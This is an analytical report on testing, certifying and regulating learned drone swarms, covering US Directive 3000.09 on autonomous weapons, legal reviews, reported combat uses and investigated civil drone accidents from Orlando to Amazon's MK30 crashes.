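The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules on the design, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline was September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a new text by early December, so the requirements described here are those of January 2023.

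Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

Suppose eight drones use a learned policy to keep formation and avoid each other. If they are unarmed, the directive does not apply. If they are armed and a person selects every target, they need testing and legal review but no special approval from senior officials. If the drones select targets themselves, they normally need that approval as well. The drones could use the same policy in all three cases, with the same chance of a collision.

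### Tests, approvals and retests

Developers must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The weapon must complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for input. Testers must also analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, which the civil drone rules described earlier do not specifically require.

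The directive gives no method for that analysis, and the number of cases grows quickly. If each of eight drones can be cruising, holding, returning or landing, the swarm has 4^8 = 65,536 combinations. Treating the drones as interchangeable reduces this to 165, but adding a fifth mode raises it to 495. Testers can't fly every combination in every kind of weather, so they have to choose which ones to test.

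The directive also sets no maximum failure rate. The department's research and engineering chief oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the directive whether one failure in 100 flights would be acceptable.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The officials check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that the design accounts for risks to non-targets. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles by engaging equipment are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approvals in urgent cases. The testing requirements are in a separate section and the waiver does not mention them, so they should still apply.

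After a weapon's initial operational tests, later changes also require evidence:

| Change | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Any software change | Tests that critical safety features still work |
| A new operating state, such as a new flight mode | Extra tests of behaviour in that state, as the department's test director decides |
| New ways of moving between states | Possibly new operational tests of the whole system |
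| Substantially different algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or countermeasures | New senior approvals for an autonomous weapon, if the change goes beyond what officials approved |

Testers must also confirm that developers can reprogram the algorithms quickly. Quick reprogramming is useful only if retesting is also quick. If an opponent changes its jamming every two weeks and retesting takes a month, the swarm will always be flying software that is either out of date or not fully tested.

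### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol. The United States is not, but its Directive 3000.09 also requires legal reviews, including for modified weapons.

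Article 36 does not prescribe a review method or require states to publish the results. For a learned controller, the lawyers depend heavily on the engineers' test evidence. Suppose a swarm stayed inside its assigned area in all 300 independent tests. By the formula for clean records, it could still leave the area in up to 1% of flights. To judge whether that is acceptable, a lawyer needs to know who is outside the area, how long the drones would stay there and what they might do, which a pass result alone does not show.

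Retraining can also undermine a legal review, because the weapon may no longer behave as the reviewer described, even though the legal rules stay the same.

### A European proposal for military aircraft

Military efforts to certify learned software have lagged behind civil ones, according to *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023). This master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich applies the civil learning-assurance objectives of the European aviation agency, EASA, to a camera system that guides air-to-air refuelling.

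The analysis starts with how crews would use the system and what would happen if it failed, then sets requirements for the camera subsystem and its neural network. Capdevila Llompart identifies gaps in the civil approach and proposes a NATO standardisation agreement.

Building on civil methods seems sensible, since military engineers face the same problem of tracing a network's weights to requirements. But a refuelling camera is much easier to assure than a swarm. Engineers can collect images of tankers and receiving aircraft in advance, whereas the situations a swarm policy faces depend on how the drones react to each other. The thesis also uses EASA's objectives for Level 1 and Level 2 AI, and those levels probably exclude most swarm policies.

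### Testing against an opponent

Most of the statistics in earlier sections assume that future flights resemble the tests, but an opponent has reason to make them different. Suppose a policy fails in one flight out of 1,000 under ordinary conditions but always fails under one unusual pattern of interference. If that pattern almost never occurs by chance, even 10,000 test flights may miss it, while an opponent who discovers the pattern can use it to make the swarm fail every time.

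Jamming also weakens protections that work well in peacetime. In the earlier example of a braking monitor, a warning arrived in time in 94% of cases when 40% of messages were lost independently, but in only 27% when 90% were lost. A jammer can also affect all the drones at once, which makes it much less useful to have several drones that could raise the alarm.

The directive counts jamming, false signals and decoys as possible causes of failure, so a developer can't dismiss them as conditions the swarm wasn't designed for. A claim such as "safe with up to 40% message loss" is still useful because it gives commanders a limit they can monitor, but an opponent may be able to push message loss past that limit.

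### Scarce data, secret results and deadlines

Combat data are scarcer than the radar records available to civil testers, and they go out of date when opponents change their equipment. Ukraine has improved the supply for some uses. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that more than 100 companies could train AI to find enemy drones using battlefield footage filmed in varied weather and at different times of day. Such footage helps with perception, but it can't show how neighbouring drones would have reacted if a learned policy had made a different move.

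Armed forces have a good reason to withhold test results, because publishing the conditions in which a swarm fails would show opponents how to defeat it. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from looking for mistakes, and one country's developers may repeat another's. An official with access to the results can still check them properly, but only if the official's office has enough staff.

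The Pentagon's own oversight of AI looks thin. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the US office overseeing responsible military AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. An audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also covered weapons projects. Officials said that AI projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026).

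The pressure for speed is growing. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to a November 30 memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The deadline is for setting up a headquarters, not for approving a swarm, but it gives an idea of the timescale. If a team flew one independent full-swarm test every day from the memo's date to the deadline, without a failure or a software change, it could show only that the failure rate was below about 1%.

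Delay is also dangerous, because troops without a new defence may die while engineers test it. To address both concerns, the June 2026 memorandum requires agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment and also requires rigorous testing. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, though some of the methods may remain classified.

### When a safe stop is not safe

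The usual backup for an unproved controller is to stop, hover, land or return home. In combat, a hovering drone is an easy target, and an opponent may get the software from a drone that lands. An armed drone on the ground could also endanger whoever finds it.

Predictable fallback behavior can give an opponent a way to stop the mission. If a swarm returns home whenever it loses contact for ten seconds, anyone who can jam the link that long can send it home. If it instead ignores lost contact, it continues without supervision.

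An opponent who triggers the backup also makes it fail more often. In the earlier example of a good policy, the backup failed about once in 100,000 flights. If jamming triggers that backup once on every flight, the backup fails about once in 1,000 flights.

The directive defines reducing failures as bringing unintended engagements down to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, and states that this does not mean never engaging targets. A drone that cannot reach its operator could stop attacking without stopping its flight, and go to a planned recovery area while keeping clear of its neighbours. Engineers would then have to verify that manoeuvre for the whole group at once, under jamming, which is much harder than verifying a brake.

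### A learned controller in a crewed fighter

The best-known public test of learned flight control in a military aircraft used the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the US Air Force began flying it with AI controllers in December 2022. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, reported that the early flights had no major problems but differed in some ways from the simulations. In September 2023 an AI controller flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

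The X-62A carried safety pilots who could switch the AI off, and the aircraft could also disconnect an experimental controller that exceeded set limits. This is the monitor-and-backup arrangement described earlier, with people as an extra layer. In April 2024 DARPA announced that the safety pilots had not needed to switch the AI off during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that there were no safety violations, because a pilot might tolerate a brief breach of a limit.

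The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, an average of about 4,800 lines per flight. This is strong evidence that engineers can update such software quickly and keep flying, but it also means that the flights did not all test the same system. Even 21 independent flights of one fixed version, all without a failure, would only put an upper limit of about 13% on the failure rate. If each flight used a different version, each version would have flown only once.

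The X-62A programme provides evidence about testing learned controllers under close supervision, but it used a single crewed test aircraft. Small drones have no pilot on board to take over, and the flights did not test how the many copies of one policy in a swarm would react to each other.

### What is known from combat

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times to coordinate small groups of drones, with people still authorising the attacks. This is good evidence that such groups have worked in combat, but a count of missions does not establish their safety because it omits how many drones collided, strayed or disappeared.

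Evidence for groups that choose targets themselves is much weaker. In June 2026, New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reported a Ukrainian test from two years earlier, based on an account by a senior figure in the country's defence industry. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. A later article in the same journal, *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), still treated the event as unconfirmed.

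The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told reporters that the drones had no connection and sent back no video. Without onboard recordings, nobody could reliably check afterwards what each drone had detected or why it attacked. The ten drones had the same instructions but may not have coordinated, so they were not necessarily a swarm. There appears to be no public test record, safety case or legal review for them.

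In a better-documented case, a single Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026, *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*). Its operators had programmed it to attack fuel tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering people. Forensic analysis found no link to an operator. Target selection may have worked as intended while flight control failed, so assurance of armed drones has to cover both.

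### The Geneva conference and the case for binding rules

The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the parties instead told a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether it should be binding.

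The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Supporters of these positions can point out that the law of war applies whatever software a weapon runs, and that commanders remain responsible for deploying it. Legal reviews and tests can also adapt faster than a treaty. Just Security notes that competing groups use the term "autonomous weapons" differently, so a treaty could fix a poor definition in place for decades.

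Supporters of binding rules reply that national policies are too easy to change or waive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the risks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law assumes a person makes a distinct decision about each attack, while decisions in a swarm arise from many machines interacting. International criminal law generally requires intent, so prosecutors may be unable to convict a commander whose drones kill someone unforeseeably while out of contact. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build the systems to be liable.

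A policy with frozen weights reacts to its surroundings but does not learn during a flight, so engineers can replay recorded inputs and study its commands. This makes Castellanos-Jankiewicz's description of machine learning systems as adapting in real time less convincing. His concern about accountability is stronger, because engineers need a recording to replay a flight, and a destroyed drone may not leave one.

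Much of the dispute is about whether testing can show how a weapon will behave under conditions that an opponent chooses. Public evidence does not show that it can for a learned swarm under heavy jamming. Binding limits on where, for how long and against what a swarm may operate would narrow the conditions testers must cover. But these limits would be hard to enforce, because a software update could remove the requirement for human approval without changing anything an inspector can see on the drone.

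## What have accidents in working fleets shown?

Civil accident investigators publish much more about drone failures than armed forces do. The best-documented accidents involved a missing file, strong wind, a software update and a newly raised crane, and no investigator has blamed a learned controller for any of them. This is only weak evidence that learned controllers are safe, because light-show drones follow scripted paths and investigators have not said which functions of Amazon's delivery drones, if any, are learned.

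### A show that took off without its flight paths

On December 21, 2024, the company Sky Elements prepared 500 small drones for a light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States, and the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* on the show gives this sequence:

1. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before showtime.
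2. The crew rebooted the whole fleet. Every system then showed green except on two drones, which they removed.
3. The drones took off in uneven layers. Nobody had sent the file containing their final flight paths.
4. As the drones moved into the first picture, they changed position and height, and some collided. One flew towards the audience.

A drone weighing about a kilogram hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest at a holiday drone show in Florida. He needed surgery, according to ABC News' *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*. About 48 drones, roughly a tenth of the swarm, were lost or recovered after the collisions.

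The virtual fence that should have kept the drones away from the crowd was also in the wrong place. The crew had rotated the show by 7°, which moves a point 100 metres from the centre of rotation by about 12 metres. They had set the fence to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre, which reduced the safety area further.

Evidently, a drone could show a green light without having the right file. A computer could have compared the files and fence settings on every drone with the approved versions, and kept the motors off until they matched. Sky Elements instead proposed more setup time, more training, and a call to the chief pilot or a deputy to confirm every step before a show. More time should help, since this crew was still fixing the network minutes before the start, but the other two measures rely on people noticing a mistake.

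After the collisions, the pilot let the show continue because he judged that pausing it and recovering the drones would be riskier. The remaining drones landed safely. Stopping and hovering, the usual backup for a single drone, may therefore be the wrong choice for hundreds of drones on crossing paths.

### Wind in Melbourne and radio trouble in Sydney

The Melbourne light show of July 2023 lost 427 of its 500 drones, more than the white paper described earlier suggested. The wind at times reached double the drones' limit of 8 m/s. These figures come from DroneXL's (2025) summary of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) official findings, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

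The ground station showed errors within 30 seconds of the start, as a few drones drifted out of formation. More lost control as the wind rose, and some collided. The pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but a drone can't do that in wind faster than its top airspeed. If its top airspeed is 12 m/s, a 16 m/s wind carries it away at 4 m/s even when it flies into the wind at full speed.

According to the ATSB, the crew had tested the show with ten drones the night before. However, a test on one evening cannot establish that the wind will be acceptable on the next. *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) recommends effective checklists and crews who know all the functions and data their system offers. An automatic block on launching above the wind limit would also be useful if it used wind measurements from the height of the show.

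A similar mass failure happened in Sydney on May 25, 2026, when the company Skymagic lost 89 of about 1,000 drones during the Vivid festival. According to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026), 83 fell into the water and six came down on a boardwalk, without injuring anyone. Skymagic blamed an unexpected change in the radio environment after take-off, which reduced some drones' positioning accuracy and triggered their failsafe. The organisers cancelled the shows on the next two nights for a review. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and expected to finish it by the end of the year.

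If Skymagic is right, many of these drones were lost because their backups worked as designed. Landing in a harbour is a reasonable way to protect an audience, but the six drones on the boardwalk are more worrying. The researchers Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that autonomous aircraft should be able to find the safest landing place and reach it while something is wrong. This would be hard for a small show drone, because it needs a good position estimate to reach the chosen place, and that estimate had failed in Sydney. The drone would need a second way of finding its position, or an empty area below.

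### An update that switched off the motors

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones, which weigh about 83 pounds each, crashed on a test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Faulty readings from their LiDAR sensors made the software treat the drones as already on the ground. The first cut power to its propellers at 217 feet, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet, according to a Bloomberg account in Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025).

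RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* gives the NTSB's probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Bloomberg reported that the update had made rain more likely to confuse the sensors. But there was no rain in the area that day, according to the NTSB's final report, which FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* cites. The accounts agree about the update, so only the role of rain is in doubt.

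Nobody was hurt, but the accident could have been very serious over a town. Without air drag, an object that falls from 217 feet would hit the ground at about 80 miles an hour.

The previous model had "squat switches", metal prongs that physically confirmed a landing. Amazon had left them off the MK30, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*. A second altitude source could have served the same purpose, because a drone that was at 200 feet a moment ago cannot have landed. Engineers could also have replayed recordings of earlier flights through the new software and checked whether it ever reported a landing in mid-air.

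The NTSB does not attribute this accident to learning, but it matters for learned controllers because runtime assurance relies on simple software like the rule that switches off the motors after landing. If that rule switches them off in flight, even a perfect policy cannot keep the drone in the air.

### Two drones and one crane

On October 1, 2025, two MK30s on delivery routes hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The NTSB's account, reproduced in Adam Report's *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA* (2025), gives these times:

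| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstructions |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stop, about 150 feet before the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58:08 | Contact with the second drone ends, about 160 feet beyond the crane |

Amazon normally scanned for obstacles in the morning and again around midday, so a crane raised just after the first scan could stand on a route for about five hours before the next one. The planned flight height was about 200 feet, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet, which left almost no vertical margin. The operator also estimated that the drones struck the boom at 150 to 165 feet, which conflicts with the first drone's last recorded height of 200 feet.

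The second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data stopped. A rule that closes a route after an unexplained loss of contact would therefore have prevented the second collision. A similar rule that grounds all drones running the same software version might have saved the second drone at Pendleton, if the crew could have landed it within four minutes.

Two Amazon MK30 delivery drones were badly damaged when they hit a crane in Arizona, and a battery caught fire. The NTSB lists no injuries, but Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that one person needed treatment for smoke inhalation. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reports that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and planned to resume them a day later. Amazon's internal review found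 no fault in the system, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions.

A system can work as designed and still hit a crane if the design relies on an old map. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested a "systemic problem". That seems fair, since both flights depended on the same scan. It is less clear why the drones did not detect the boom themselves. The MK30 has an onboard perception system that looks for clear places to land, but the record of the first collision on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database, gives no probable cause.

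### When avoiding one hazard means hitting another

Amazon calls the emergency backup on its MK30 delivery drone a "safe contingent landing". In February 2025 its staff tested this at Pendleton by placing a cart in the delivery area and flying another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended, hit the cart and came to rest on the ground. It then took off again without a command, started to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle.

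This was a good test because it combined two hazards that the drone might have handled separately. It also exposed a second fault, in which the software switched the motors on just after a crash landing, when they should have stayed off. At Pendleton in December, the software had switched them off too early. Engineers who fix one fault have to check that they have not made the other more likely.

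Thin cables are a recurring problem in commercial service. On November 18, 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. The drone's propellers were damaged, but it made a safe contingent landing. Amazon reported the event and paid for the repair. The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB declined to, calling it a "non-action event".

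A year later, on November 20, 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, also while climbing after a delivery. This one lost a propeller, according to the customer, and crashed onto a neighbour's garage, where it became tangled in power lines. Gil (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that nobody was injured and that the FAA is investigating. The customer's home is now on a no-drone list, but this doesn't protect other homes with overhead cables.

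The two events show how a minor incident can be an early warning of a worse one. They do not prove that the drone has a general weakness with cables, since it may have avoided thousands of other cables.

### What the causes have in common

Several accidents had more than one cause, so some appear twice here:

| Cause | Accidents | What might have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong configuration | Orlando | An automatic check of every drone's files and fence |
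| Sensing | Pendleton 2024; Sydney, by the operator's account | A second, independent sensor |
| Software update | Pendleton 2024 | Replaying old flights through the new version |
| Procedure | Melbourne, Tolleson | Launch blocks for high wind or a lost drone |
| Interaction between robots | Pendleton 2025; collisions after the first fault in Orlando and Melbourne | Stress tests that combine hazards |
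| Learned behaviour | None identified | Not applicable |

The cable strikes are missing because investigators have not published a cause for either.

Judging by the published causes, proofs about a neural network would not have prevented any of these accidents. A barrier filter cannot avoid a crane or a cable that the drone has not detected. The monitors in Phillips and colleagues' outdoor experiment might have helped in Orlando, where the drones collided with each other. But the radios in that experiment had trouble with only eight drones, and the Orlando show had about 500.

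A safety case could have done more at Tolleson. The claim "the route is clear" assumes that nobody has raised a crane since the last scan, and an assessor could easily have challenged that assumption. Challenging it would have been just as useful if a learned policy had been flying the drone.

Most of the learned swarms described in earlier sections have flown only a few times outside laboratories, so they have had little opportunity to cause accidents in service. The accident record is therefore not evidence that learned behaviour is a minor risk. Light shows avoid the main difficulty of a swarm by calculating every path in advance.

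Warehouse accidents are harder to learn from because companies publish less about them. Ocado blamed a 2021 fire at its warehouse in Erith, London, on a collision between three robots on the grid where they collect groceries. Collisions should be nearly impossible if each robot reserves its space, but Ocado's brief public explanation did not make clear whether the reservation, the position estimate or the brakes failed.

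### How often do fleets fail?

An accident count means little without the exposure, which is the number of flights, operating hours or robots it covers. An operator with one crash in 20,000 flights has ten times the crash rate of an operator with five crashes in a million flights.

Amazon's figures are among the better ones for delivery drones, but they are vague. Gil reports that the company makes nearly 6,000 flights a day and delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages in 2026 up to late November. At that daily rate, it would have made almost two million flights over the same period, so either the service has grown very quickly or a flight is not the same as a delivery.

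At least two MK30s crashed in commercial service during that time, one into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February and the other in Michigan. That is one known crash per 100,000 deliveries if Amazon made 200,000, or one per 450,000 if it made 900,000. Any crashes that never reached the news would make the true rate higher.

A fleet of this size can collect evidence far faster than any research team. By the earlier formula for clean records, 300,000 independent flights without a crash would show that the crash rate was below one in 100,000. Amazon now flies that many in 50 days, though the software would have to stay the same throughout. Showing a low enough death rate takes much longer because deaths are so rare. The MK30 cruises at up to 73 miles an hour and serves customers within about 7.5 miles, so its longest round trip takes about 12 minutes at top speed. At 6,000 such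 trips a day, the fleet would fly about 1,200 hours daily. It would need about seven years without a death to show a rate below one per million flight hours, Europe's target for people on the ground.

Light shows also have large flight totals. Li (2026) reports in *How a spectacular aerial show by China-US team brought Chinese drone tech* that Damoda, the Chinese company that made the Melbourne drones, and Sky Elements, which ran the Orlando show, carried out 71,207 drone flights in three days in Texas. That many flights could show a lot about reliability, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the number of failures.

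For swarms, it especially matters whether failures are counted per drone flight or per show. Vivid Sydney planned 22 shows with about 1,000 drones each, or about 22,000 drone flights. If the season had run in full and nothing else had gone wrong, the 89 losses would have been 0.4% of drone flights, but one show in 22 would have had a mass failure. The rate per flight is useful for planning drone replacements, but the rate per show matters more when deciding where the audience can stand.

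Some crash rates would be unfair to compare even with good counts of flights or operating hours. The delivery companies Wing and Zipline have together made over two million deliveries, according to FLYING, but a delivery over farmland is easier than one over cables and garages. A crash by an 83-pound drone is also much more dangerous than one by a 2-pound show drone. For warehouses, Amazon's announcement of its millionth robot gives the number deployed but not how many hours the robots run or how often they collide. Operators would need to publish how much they fly and how often they crash, by aircraft type and surroundings, and how severe the crashes are, before anyone could rank them on safety.

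### Should accident reports identify learned components?

Nobody can tell from public accident data whether learned components make fleets safer or more dangerous. In the NTSB's record of the cart accident, for example, the coded findings include "Aircraft control - Pilot", even though the drone detected the aircraft above it and descended by itself. Someone searching the database for failures of autonomous behaviour could easily miss this accident.

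Reports on ordinary drone accidents also contain classification errors. A contributor to Commercial UAV News describes asking for corrections to a report that classified a mid-air collision as a collision with an object or terrain. According to the same article, NTSB reports are public but fairly brief, while FAA reports usually cover causes in more depth but are private.

Many incidents need no report. In the United States, Part 107 requires operators to report an accident only if it causes a serious injury, a loss of consciousness, or more than $500 of damage to property other than the drone. An operator therefore doesn't have to tell the FAA if two drones in a swarm destroy each other over an empty field, even though this is the kind of accident that would reveal a bad avoidance policy.

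Private registers such as The Machine Record, which collects incidents involving commercial robots, fill part of the gap. Its entry *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* lists the date, place, model and type of harm, but not the type of controller. The entry relies on press reports, and a register like this cannot include details that companies have not released.

Defenders of the present system can point out that it works well for individual accidents. Investigators found the missing file in Orlando and the faulty update in Pendleton without a "machine learning" box on a form. Such a box might mislead people, because a drone with a learned camera system can crash for unrelated reasons. More reporting also costs money, which would burden small operators most. Operators would in any case report flight hours and certain malfunctions under the proposed Part 108.

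These are good arguments against treating every accident with a learned component as a failure of learning, but they do not show how to compare accident rates. Suppose that 20 of 100 reported crashes involve drones with learned avoidance. If those drones make 10% of all flights, they crash 2.25 times as often as the others. If they make half of all flights, they crash only a quarter as often. Regulators need to know both which crashes involved learned avoidance and how much those drones flew. Investigating individual accidents does not reliably provide either.

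The extra information could be limited to which functions are learned, which software version was running, whether a learned component was in control just before the accident, and whether a backup took over. Operators would not have to reveal the network's weights. Many drones already record the necessary data, and the drones in Orlando each carried a memory card that investigators could analyse. For cars, the NTSB called for crash recording and automatic crash notification after two fatal crashes involving Ford's partial automation system.

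Near misses and minor incidents should be in the same record. The Waco cable strike was too small for an NTSB investigation, but a public account of why the drone hit the cable could have helped other operators, and perhaps Amazon, before the crash in Michigan.
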